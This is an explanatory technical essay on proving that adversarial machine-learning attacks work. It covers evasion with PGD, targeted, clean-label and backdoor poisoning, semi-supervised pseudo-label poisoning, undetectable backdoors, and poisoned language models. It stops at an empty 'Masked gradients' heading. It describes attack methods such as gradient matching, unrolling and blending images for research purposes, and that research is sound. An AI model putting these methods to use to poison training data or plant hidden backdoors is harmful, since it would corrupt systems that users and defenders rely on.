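# Formal guarantees for attacks on deep and semi-supervised learning

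## What an attack claims, and what would prove it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on it between 2021 and July 2024. Researchers usually support an attack with experiments, in which they run it against a trained network or a training set and report how often it succeeded. A *formal guarantee* for an attack, which is rare for deep networks, is a proof that the attack succeeds with at least a stated probability under stated assumptions about the data, the learner and the attacker.

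Either kind of evidence can support the claim that "the attack works", but that claim has several meanings, and evidence that settles one can be irrelevant to another. Distinguishing them requires some defined terms.

### Training a classifier, and attacking it

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". A deep neural network computes f through many layers of simple arithmetic, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means choosing the weights. The trainer gathers examples with known labels and picks a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. The usual loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives the true label a probability of 0.1.

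Ideally, the trainer would find the weights with the smallest total loss on the training set, which is called empirical risk minimisation. This is generally impossible for deep networks, as Carlini (2021) notes in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, so trainers use *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) instead. SGD starts from random weights and processes small batches of examples in random order, making a small change to the weights for each batch to lower the loss on it. Two runs on the same data with different random numbers (different *seeds*) produce different networks.

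An *evasion attack* happens after training and changes only the input. The attacker can use the same calculation the trainer uses to find which small change to each pixel would raise the loss, then change the pixels that way. After a few such steps, the network may label a photograph of a cat "dog", even though a person still sees the same cat. The altered photograph is an *adversarial example*, an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies it.

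In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker changes the training data so that a model somebody else trains on it behaves as the attacker wants. *Indiscriminate* poisoning lowers overall accuracy. In an early case that Carlini recounts, Nelson and colleagues reduced a spam filter's accuracy to chance by altering 1 per cent of its training data. *Targeted* poisoning changes the output on one chosen input, so that the model labels a particular photograph of a plane "bird" but classifies other photographs as before. *Backdoor* poisoning changes the output whenever the input contains a *trigger*, a pattern that the attacker can add to any input. NIST cites face-recognition systems in which a pair of sunglasses served as the trigger.

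The crudest way to poison a dataset is to insert wrong labels, which a person checking the data would notice. In *clean-label* poisoning, every labelled example the attacker inserts has a label a human would accept, such as a picture of a dog with faint added noise, labelled "dog".

*Semi-supervised learning* trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, researchers may keep as few as 40 of the 50,000 training labels. The model guesses a label for an unlabelled photograph, called a *pseudo-label*, and then trains on it as though a person had supplied it. An attacker can exploit this without changing any labels. Carlini adds unlabelled images that gradually blend from a correctly labelled picture, such as one of a bird, into the target picture, and the pseudo-label "bird" spreads from one image to the next.

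A *threat model* specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants. In the blending attack, the attacker knows the type of network, the training algorithm and at least one labelled example, and may add unlabelled images. The aim is to make the model give a chosen image a chosen wrong label. The *poison budget* is the number or fraction of training examples the attacker controls, which in this attack can be as little as 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled images. The *attack success rate* is the share of trials, or of triggered inputs, on which the attacker achieves the aim.

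### Four meanings of "it works"

A paper that reports a working attack can make four kinds of claim. A *single-case claim* is that the attack worked in one case, on a particular network and photograph. A *rate claim* is that the attack works at a certain rate. A *class-wide claim* covers every learner of a stated class, including those that nobody has trained. An *optimality claim* is that no other attack on the same budget does better.

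For evasion, the single-case claim is short. Let y be the true label of x, let ‖d‖ be the size of a change d to the input, and let ε be the limit on that size. The claim is:

there is a d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + d) ≠ y.

Under one common measure of size, ε is the most that any single pixel's value may change. To prove the claim, the attacker only needs to provide d. Anyone who has the model can then measure d, run f on x + d and check the output, regardless of how the attacker found d or how much luck was involved. The proof also assumes that a change this small leaves the true label unchanged, which running the model cannot verify. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states this assumption explicitly.

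Poisoning needs a rate claim. Write D for the clean data, P for the poison, s for the seed and T for the training algorithm, so that T(D ∪ P, s) is the trained model. The claim is:

Pr[ T(D ∪ P, s) meets the attacker's aim ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of D and s, and δ is the chance of failure. For targeted poisoning the aim is that the model gives the target x* the attacker's label y*.

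The claim that a poisoning attack works is about what happens when somebody else trains a model, on their own sample of data and with their own random seed. Inspecting one poisoned model can confirm that it mislabels the target, but that model is only one outcome of a random process. Some images are so close to the border between two classes that models trained on clean data would occasionally mislabel them too, so a single run cannot show whether the poison caused the error.

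Experimenters estimate an attack's success rate by repeating the training run, which takes a lot of computing time. In Carlini's opening experiment, the attack succeeded in seven of eight trials, which gives a standard 95 per cent confidence interval from about 47 per cent to more than 99 per cent. The number of trials was small because one training run took 20 hours on a graphics processor. To support a success probability of 99 per cent at the same level of confidence, Carlini would have needed about 300 runs without a failure, or about 6,000 processor-hours for one setting of the attack.

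Those eight trials also used eight different pairs of pictures, so the rate mixes the luck of training with the choice of target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*. They took 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, and trained eight models for each of the 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.94 per cent, but it is a poor guide for an attacker with one particular picture in mind, because 58.67 per cent of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.44 per cent succeeded in fewer than 40 per cent of their runs. The choice of poisoned examples also matters. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned language models, success rates across three random samples of data had a median standard error of 5.1 percentage points, but in one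 setting the rate averaged 63.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 16.2 points.

Backdoors add another layer of chance. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, define the attacker's goal as a model f with

Pr[ f(patch(x)) = y_p ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where patch(x) is the input with the trigger added, y_p is the attacker's label and the probability is over fresh inputs. Since the training data and the seed are random too, a full guarantee also needs a probability that training yields such a model at all. A bare "95 per cent success" might mean that every trained model mislabels 95 per cent of triggered inputs, or that 95 per cent of trained models mislabel all of them. A defender would care a good deal which.

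No number of experiments can prove a claim about an infinite class, such as every network of a given depth and width trained by SGD on a given type of data. Experiments test only a few cases, and proving the claim for the rest requires an argument that starts from the definition of the class.

Optimality is harder still to show by trying. In evasion, the quantity at stake is the average over inputs of the worst loss that any permitted change can cause:

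E[ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + d), y) ].

Carlini and colleagues note that enumerating every permitted change would reveal a model's worst case, but that this is usually intractable. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, concede that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the worst input. They argue that a standard attack comes close because 100,000 random restarts ended at very similar losses, though they allow that isolated worse points may exist. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) introduces a benchmark for finding the implementations that best expose a model's worst case, but the top-ranked attack is only the best of those tested, and a stronger one may exist. Ruling that out takes a *certificate*, a proved limit on the harm that any attack within a threat model can do to a given model or training procedure. If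 a certificate limits the damage to 30 wrong answers in 100 and an attack causes 30, no attack within the same threat model can do better.

### What a proof must fix

A backdoor theorem in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) states a complete guarantee. The learner receives clean examples drawn from a distribution, plus examples with the attacker's trigger and label, and picks a classifier with the lowest error on the combined set. If there are enough examples of both kinds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier errs on at most a small fraction of clean inputs and gives the attacker's label on all but a small fraction of triggered ones. The theorem gives a formula for how many clean examples are enough, and the number grows with the flexibility of the learner's class of functions and with log(1/δ). Any proof of a poisoning attack has to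 specify the same things: where the clean data comes from, how many examples of each kind there are, how the learner picks a classifier, what counts as success, and how likely success is.

- It needs the distribution of the clean data, or some property of it. Peinemann and colleagues assume a known limit on the length of every input, which is easy to satisfy for images. A theorem about data from a bell curve may have no bearing on photographs.
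- It needs the learner and the training algorithm. A learner that finds the lowest training error exactly is a convenient fiction for deep networks, since SGD comes with no such promise, and this is one reason why deep training resists proof.
- The attacker's knowledge matters, and so does its timing. An attacker who sees the clean data can fit the poison to it, and one who does not must choose poison that works for nearly every sample. Earlier proofs for a single poisoned example assumed an attacker who knew the exact data or its distribution; Peinemann and colleagues prove a version that needs only rough facts about the data and the training.
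- The budget can be a number or a fraction, and the two are not interchangeable. In the experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), success followed the absolute number of poisoned examples that a language model had met in training, across different poisoning rates.
- The success probability means little until the proof states what is random: the data, the seed, the target, the test inputs, or the attacker's own choices.
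- Finally there is the effect on clean accuracy. Drop this condition and a backdoor becomes trivial, because a model that gives the attacker's label to everything satisfies the rest. The cost can be real even for an effective attack. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, tested WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, on the hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100. With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned it succeeded on 99.8 per cent of triggered images, while accuracy on clean images was 66.8 per cent against 73.3 for an unpoisoned model.

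All of this assumes that the attacker's aim can be defined formally. This is easy for a classifier, because a label either equals y* or does not. It is often harder for language models. For example, a proof that a poisoned chatbot gives harmful answers would need a formal definition of "harmful". *Position* (2025) argues that the field has moved to problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate.

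### Stealth is a separate claim

An attack can be guaranteed to succeed and still be easy to detect. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection out of their theorems. They prove that the poison works if the learner trains on it, but a learner who first screens out odd examples might never train on it.

Experiments cannot prove that an attack is stealthy, for much the same reason that they cannot prove it is optimal. Tajalli and colleagues distinguish the measurable traces of a backdoor from the ideal property, which is that a backdoored system is hard to tell from a clean one. They observe that no finite set of tests can cover every way to look for a backdoor. They measured the traces of ten attacks in the image, in the network's internal features and in its weights. Attacks with faint triggers often left strong traces inside the network, and no family of attacks was stealthy in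 all three places.

Proving that a backdoor is undetectable requires a definition of detection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that makes the model approve a loan if someone changes a few digits of the requested amount in a secret way. Random tests would not help the bank much. By the arithmetic of Carlini and colleagues, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a fault that appears once in a billion inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell whether a model came from an honest or a dishonest trainer noticeably better than by guessing. The detector can only query the model in the black-box version of this definition,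 but also gets the weights in the white-box version. The paper proves that both kinds of backdoor exist, assuming that certain cryptographic problems are hard.

These proofs also have conditions. They assume a dishonest trainer, who in the white-box constructions tampers with the random numbers used in training but not with the data. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoned data would usually be detectable in this strict sense. Their white-box result also covers only networks with a single layer of random weights from a known distribution, a restriction that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) stresses. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs backdoors in deep networks that even a detector with unlimited computing power cannot detect. It requires a first layer that is random, frozen and much narrower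 than the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and integer inputs. Its backdoor finds inputs that are far apart but get nearly the same output, which are not adversarial examples in the sense above.

A proof that a backdoor is hidden also does not show that it gives its owner any power. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider with no key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the owner's, so the backdoor gives its owner no advantage even though it is well hidden.

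### When a demonstration is enough

Cryptographers don't require anyone to prove anything about an attack in advance. *Quantum Security of Cryptographic Primitives* (2017) describes the standard practice, in which a scheme's designer rigorously defines security, models the adversary and lists the assumptions. Because a security claim covers all attacks, the burden of proof is on the designer, and one working break within the model refutes the claim, however many earlier attacks failed.

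An attack on a defence against evasion can be proved by producing adversarial examples that fool the defended model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security (2018)* demonstrates attacks on seven published defences, and a theorem about the attacks could not have made the refutation firmer. The attack must respect the defence's threat model. Carlini and colleagues note that if a defence promises robustness to changes of size at most 1.5 under one measure, an adversarial example that is small under a different measure may be useful research but does not break the defence. Most defences also promise a level of accuracy under attack, so a single adversarial example is seldom enough. The attacker has to produce enough of them, each proved in the same way, to push accuracy below the promised figure.

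One successful attack is not always enough to refute the guarantee of a defence for training data. It refutes a guarantee that poisoning never succeeds, but if the guarantee is that poisoning succeeds in at most 1 per cent of training runs, the successful run may be within that 1 per cent. The attacker then has to estimate the success rate.

A successful demonstration is a poor predictor of how an attack will perform in other settings. Tajalli and colleagues tested Adap-Patch, an attack designed to leave little trace in a network's internal features, on one type of network with 0.3 per cent of the data poisoned. It succeeded on 92.2 per cent of triggered images on CIFAR-10, but only 2.98 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 0.26 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet. Poisoning more data did not reliably help. With 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, success fell to 30.1 per cent. Somebody who had seen only the first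 result would have had no warning of the others, whereas a theorem with conditions that could be checked on a new dataset would have given some warning.

A run of broken defences also cannot show that no defence is possible, since the next one may hold. Showing that requires a proof about all defences of some kind, such as the one by Goldwasser and colleagues. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in a training method whose classifiers have no adversarial examples, then there is another classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can tell it from the robust one. The argument applies even to training methods that nobody has invented yet. It rules out only inspection of the finished model as a defence. The bank could still supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company had used them.

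## Why training a deep network resists proof

Proving that a poisoning attack works requires predicting the outcome of someone else's training run. The attacker's choices affect the model's output only through its weights. Thousands of small SGD steps produce those weights, and nobody has a formula for the result.

### A problem inside a problem

Write θ for the weights, P for the poison and θ(P) for whatever weights training returns when P is in the data. Let J(θ) score the attacker's success. For indiscriminate poisoning, J can be the model's loss on clean test examples. For targeted poisoning it can be the model's confidence in the attacker's label for the target picture. The attacker's problem is then:

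choose P to maximise J(θ(P)).

A second problem sits inside this one, because the trainer is also optimising something. The usual formulation, which Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, apply to several kinds of attack, supposes that training succeeds completely:

θ(P) = the θ that minimises L(θ, P),

where L is the total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Lu (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, treats this as a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes the best response. The attacker leads and the trainer follows.

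An attacker can search for good poison by hill climbing, repeatedly training on the current poison and then changing it slightly in the direction that raises J. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes such attacks. To find the direction, the attacker needs to know how the trained weights change with the poison. The implicit function theorem gives this derivative under certain conditions.

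At a minimum of the training loss, the slope with respect to every weight is zero:

∇L(θ(P), P) = 0,

where ∇ takes slopes in the weights only. Suppose this stays true as P varies a little. Then the left side is constant, so its rate of change is also zero. That rate has two parts. Moving the poison changes the slope directly, at a rate M. It also moves the weights, which changes the slope at a rate H · dθ/dP, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. So

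M + H · dθ/dP = 0, and therefore dθ/dP = −H⁻¹M.

If g is the slope of J with respect to the weights, the chain rule gives the direction the attacker wants:

dJ/dP = −gᵀH⁻¹M.

The formula gives the right answer for a very simple learner. Suppose training finds the average θ of n clean numbers and one poisoned number p by minimising half the sum of squared distances from θ to each number. Then M = −1 and H = n + 1, so dθ/dp = 1/(n + 1), which is how far an average moves when one of its n + 1 numbers moves by one.

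The formula is slow to compute for large models. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Attackers can avoid building the matrix by solving Hv = g approximately, as Lu does for neural networks. This makes the calculation faster, but it does not help if the formula does not apply.

It applies to learners with a bowl-shaped (convex) loss and a single lowest point, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Deep networks violate these conditions, partly because H often has no inverse. For example, in a tiny network that computes f(x) = a·b·x, doubling a and halving b leaves f unchanged, so the best weights form a curve instead of a point, and the loss is flat along that curve. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes non-invertible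 Hessians as a general feature of modern deep networks.

Practitioners also tend to stop training before reaching a minimum, to save computing time or avoid overfitting. The slope is then not zero, as the first step of the derivation requires it to be. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that even for well-behaved learners, too loose a stopping criterion can make the computed gradient too imprecise to use. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) points out that hard limits on the weights can also leave the trained solution without a derivative, even when it varies continuously with the data. For example, if a weight would equal p but may not go below zero, training returns max(0, p), which has a corner at p = 0.

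### One poison, two outcomes

The most serious trouble is that a deep network's loss has many minima, and the formula follows only the one where training happened to end. Here is an invented illustration with a single weight t. Let the training loss be

(t² − 1)²/4 + h·t,

where the first term comes from the clean data and h·t is what the poison adds. The attacker wants t to end up negative. The slope of this loss is t³ − t + h. Without poison, h is 0 and there are two equally good minima, at −1 and +1, with a hump between them at 0.

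With h = 0.01, the slope at t = 0 is 0.01, so gradient descent with small steps moves t left and ends near −1.005. At t = 0.1 the slope is 0.001 − 0.1 + 0.01 = −0.089, so gradient descent from there moves t right and ends near +0.995. The same poison therefore succeeds from only one of the two starting points.

The implicit gradient does not reveal this. The curvature is 3t² − 1, which is 2 at both t = −1 and t = +1, so the formula predicts that the poison will shift t by −0.01/2 = −0.005. This prediction is correct at both minima, but it doesn't help the attacker, who needs t to jump from one to the other.

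The poison changes the outcome for a few runs. It moves the top of the hump from 0 to about 0.01, so a run that starts at 0.005 ends near −1 instead of +1. If starting points are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the attacker's success rate rises only from 50 per cent to 50.5 per cent, but an experimenter who started runs only at t = 0 would have recorded a success.

A guarantee for every starting point is possible here, but it takes more poison. Once h exceeds 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, which is more than 38 times the original amount, the right-hand minimum disappears and t ends up negative wherever it started. As h approaches this value, the curvature at the right-hand minimum shrinks to zero. The formula divides by that curvature, so it predicts an ever larger shift and gives no prediction once the curvature reaches zero.

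Real networks show a similar sensitivity. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for a while, copied it, changed one copy slightly, and trained both copies further with identical randomness. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different minima, with higher loss on the straight line between them. The effect faded quickly as training went on. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialised ones, and wider or shallower networks were also more stable, though some instability near the start always remained. These results mean that a proof cannot assume that a small change in training leads to a nearby network. They do not show that poisoning is equally erratic, because networks at different minima can still classify most pictures alike.

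### What attackers compute instead

*Unrolling*, one substitute for the implicit gradient, does not assume that training reaches a minimum. The attacker picks starting weights, runs a fixed number of training steps, and uses the chain rule to differentiate the final weights through all of those steps. Muñoz-González and colleagues used between 60 and 200 steps, and retraced the training backwards to avoid storing every intermediate set of weights.

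The resulting gradient is exact for that run, but the victim will start from different random weights, process the data in a different order and probably train for longer. Attackers can reduce their dependence on one run by averaging over several. In one comparison that Lu reports, the attack unrolls only two steps at a time but uses 24 models. The calculation still doesn't bound the attack's effect on a model outside those 24.

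Failed attacks that use unrolling are also hard to interpret. Lu found neural networks surprisingly resistant to indiscriminate poisoning, and asked whether the problem is inherently difficult or the optimisers are poor. Hill climbing can stop at a poor local maximum, so a weak result does not show that no stronger attack exists.

In *gradient matching*, which Xu and colleagues ran against 100 pictures of planes, the attacker holds the model at its clean weights and shapes the poison so that its training gradient points in the direction that would produce the wanted error. The calculation is sound at those weights, but training changes them, and the attacker has no proof that the gradients will stay aligned.

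If the victim's architecture is unknown, the attacker can train a stand-in model, called a *surrogate*, and hope that poison made for it also works on the victim. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this on spam and malware detection. Poison made for one linear classifier did about as much damage to another, but less to a small neural network. Poison made for the neural network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and the training scheme, because surrogate attacks had lost much of their success in an earlier benchmark. To prove that poison made for one model works on another, an attacker would need a bound on how differently the two models can respond to it.

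### Influence functions and their fragility

*Influence functions* estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly less. They come from the robust statistics of the 1970s and contain the same inverse Hessian as the attacker's gradient. The estimated effect of removing a training example z on the loss at a test example z′ is proportional to

∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

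where ℓ is the loss on one example and the gradients and H are those at the final weights. An attacker can use this to choose which examples to poison, and a theorist can use it to argue that a few poisoned examples will move the weights far enough.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate in small networks but often wrong in very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The cause is disputed. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) called it unclear and re-examined the earlier experiments. According to *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), the 2023 paper attributes part of the effect to how the evaluation was designed.

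Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between the estimate and actual retraining into five parts, and found that three of them account for most of it:

- Real retraining starts from fresh random weights, whereas the formula starts from the present ones.
- Users add a *damping* term to make the Hessian invertible, which has the side effect of holding the new weights close to the old.
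- The present weights are usually not at a minimum.

The other two parts, which come from treating the response as linear and from solving the equations approximately, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question", roughly how the model would change if its other predictions had to stay about the same. That can be useful for finding mislabelled data, but an attacker whose victim trains from scratch needs to know how the model would change without that constraint.

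Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They argue that the mismatch is partly noise, because removing one example from a large dataset changes the result far less than changing the seed does. They also prove, without assuming a convex loss, that the derivative from unrolling approaches the influence formula, apart from a component along flat directions of the loss. The proof requires that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, that training converges to a local minimum and that some further conditions hold. On a small regression task, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90 per cent late in training. The theorem concerns a tiny change in the weight of one example in the limit of endless training, so it does not guarantee what happens when an attacker adds a batch of poison to a finite run.

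More recently, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) write in *Under the Influence* that the formula is well defined "only under assumptions that neural networks usually violate". They trained language models with and without the sentences that carry a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence scores picked out those sentences. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact itself.

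Theorists still use influence functions. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to estimate how poisoning changes the weights. The paper presents a backdoor attack with "provable theoretical guarantees" and reports success rates of at least 90 per cent with 0.01 per cent of the data poisoned. Its main proposition assumes that training converges and that the poisoned weights end up within a fixed distance of the clean ones. Proving those two things is much of what makes deep training hard to analyse.

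### Chance and missing information

Strictly speaking, θ(P) does not exist, because the trained weights also depend on the seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat training as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the dataset. The attacker's problem becomes:

choose P to maximise the average of J(θ(P, s)) over seeds s.

Even the average over training runs can be misleading. In a small experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Similarly, two poisons with the same average effect could differ in reliability.

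A proof has to cover both the starting weights and the order of the data. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) shows that order alone can matter. Its attack chooses which examples a network is trained on first, without altering any example or label. The networks kept learning, but after five passes through the data they were still less accurate than normally trained ones. Random orders will seldom do this much harm, and an attack can still work despite randomness. In *PoisonForge*, no random data sample reversed the main findings, even in the settings where success rates varied most.

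The clean data is usually unknown too. A proof that assumes only a few properties of the data, instead of a full distribution, covers more datasets but must hold for the least favourable one. Semi-supervised learning adds a feedback loop, since the pseudo-labels depend on the weights they help to train.

### What computational hardness implies

Some questions about a network stay hard even after training, when the weights are known. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considers networks built from *ReLU* units, which output max(0, a) for an input a. It proves that deciding whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits is NP-complete. No efficient algorithm can answer every such question unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

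ReLU units can express logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "a or b or c". A network built from many such pieces can encode a large logical puzzle, and finding an input with the right output then amounts to solving the puzzle. Each unit is also either on or off, and the network is linear once every unit's state is fixed. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, too many to check one by one.

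This result covers the worst case, so the networks people train may still be easy to attack. Attackers regularly find adversarial examples with a few gradient steps, and exact solvers settle many moderate-sized cases. Showing that evasion is possible in a single case takes only one input, but certificates and optimality claims may require ruling out an enormous number of combinations, so the result is a bigger obstacle to them. It also concerns a finished network, so it does not explain why training is hard to predict.

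Hardness results for poisoning need the same caution. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) notes that finding the best poison is NP-hard in general, and that the attacker's problem is non-convex even when the learner's is convex. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) notes that two-level problems can be NP-hard even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one is quadratic. These results offer a defender little reassurance, because an attacker does not need the best poison.

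### Are proofs about simple models worth having?

Three recent papers on backdoors say plainly that the theory is weak. Peinemann and colleagues write that we cannot yet tell from theory whether and when such attacks will succeed, "not even for linear models let alone for MLPs" (plain multi-layer networks). Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, describe current work as "largely empirical or reliant on lower dimensional bounds". Feng and colleagues call most backdoor attacks "engineering-driven" rather than "theory-driven". All three groups also offer theory of their own, so they have some incentive to make the gap look wide.

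A sceptic could accept that the gap exists but see little point in filling it with theorems about toy models. Nobody recognises photographs with a linear classifier trained on bell-curve data, whereas a good experiment can test something close to the real target. Experiments can also produce predictions without a theorem. Xu and colleagues trained clean models from 100 random starts and recorded how often the models classified each picture correctly during training. Poisoning attacks succeeded 93.83 per cent of the time on average against pictures that the models often got wrong. For pictures that the models classified reliably, the average fell as low as 47.28 per cent for some of the attacker's labels.

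A simple model can explain behaviour that experiments only show. Flynn and colleagues trained a deep network, ResNet-18, on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5 per cent of the data poisoned. As they made the trigger in the training data stronger, the attack's success rose, peaked and then fell. They proved that for linear models with convex losses, trained on Gaussian data, the model's response to the trigger also peaks at a finite strength. The proof shows that when the trigger is very strong, the model classifies the poisoned examples so easily that they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so training does little to increase the model's reliance on the trigger.

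The choice of toy model matters. Flynn and colleagues also found that stronger triggers raise accuracy on clean inputs, and traced this to noise that disappears from the analysis under the classical assumption that there are far more examples than dimensions. Their theorem does not cover ResNet-18. It provides a testable explanation for that network, but the evidence that the attack peaks there is still an average over 25 training runs.

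## Experiments with altered inputs

Experiments on evasion need no new training runs, so they take much less compute than experiments on poisoning, and researchers have done far more of them. But researchers have often misread the results, usually by concluding that a network was robust when the attack was just weak.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack on image classifiers is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). In its usual form it is a white-box attack, which needs the network's weights. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, pixel values run from 0 to 255 and no pixel may change by more than 8. The attack then works as follows:

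1. Add a random number between −8 and 8 to every pixel.
2. Calculate, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss on the true label.
3. Move every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than 8 from its original value, put it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 20 times, and check whether the network now gives a wrong label.

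In symbols, each round computes

x′ = Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is the step size and Π is the projection. A pixel that was 120 in the original image may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If it starts at 125 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 127 and then to 129, and the projection returns it to 128.

Like other hill-climbing methods, PGD can stop at a local peak. Proofs that gradient steps succeed cover only restricted kinds of network, so Mądry and colleagues turned to experiments.

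### The first-order adversary

In one experiment, PGD started from 100,000 random points around each of five images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and the loss dipped on the straight line between them, which indicates that the loss has many separate peaks of similar height.

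From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. They call such an attacker a *first-order adversary* and compare this restriction to the one in cryptography, where security proofs consider only attackers with limited computing time. If the conjecture is true, a network that resists PGD resists every attack of this type.

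The measurements cover ten images, a few networks, one algorithm and one loss function. If none of 100,000 random starts leads to an unusually high peak, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 starts in 100,000 would. If one start in a million led to such a peak, the test would still miss it about nine times in ten. Restarts also cannot reveal a fault that all the runs share, such as a badly chosen loss. It is a conjecture that if PGD finds nothing better, no other gradient attack will.

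Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on adversarial examples made with PGD (*adversarial training*) and then tested them against other attacks. The CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images, 50.0 per cent after seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent after 20. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2 per cent with 40 steps and one start to 89.3 per cent with 100 steps and 20 starts, so the measured accuracy depended on how long they ran the attack. They published both networks and invited others to find stronger attacks.

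*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. It slightly lowered the accuracy of the published CIFAR-10 network, from a reported 47.04 per cent to 44.04, and that of the MNIST network, from 89.62 to 88.50. The conjecture has held up well for networks like these. On MNIST, however, the most effective attack was a random search that uses no gradients. It lowered accuracy to 88.56 per cent, while the best gradient attack in the suite lowered it only to 90.57. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which concerns only attackers who rely on gradients, but it means that resistance to gradient attacks can overstate resistance to attack in general.

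### What the surviving images show

Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack lowers this to 60. The 35 adversarial examples prove that *robust accuracy*, the share of images that the classifier gets right under every permitted change, is at most 60 per cent on those images. It could be lower, because a better attack might cause errors on ten of the remaining 60 images, or on all of them.

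A weaker attack can still lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose that, on 100 test images, one attack lowers accuracy to 60 per cent and a second lowers it only to 65 per cent. If 12 of the second attack's 30 successes are on images that the first failed to break, robust accuracy is at most 48 per cent. Good evaluations therefore count an image as broken if any of several attacks breaks it. Using the result to estimate accuracy on new images adds sampling error of about three percentage points either way for a test on 1,000 images.

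Only a proof can set a lower limit on a network's robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested one MNIST network that was certified to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32 per cent. Their attacks lowered its accuracy to 93.96 per cent, so the true value lies between those two figures. Most defended networks have no certificate, so the true value could be anywhere between zero and the accuracy measured under attack.

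### Masked gradients

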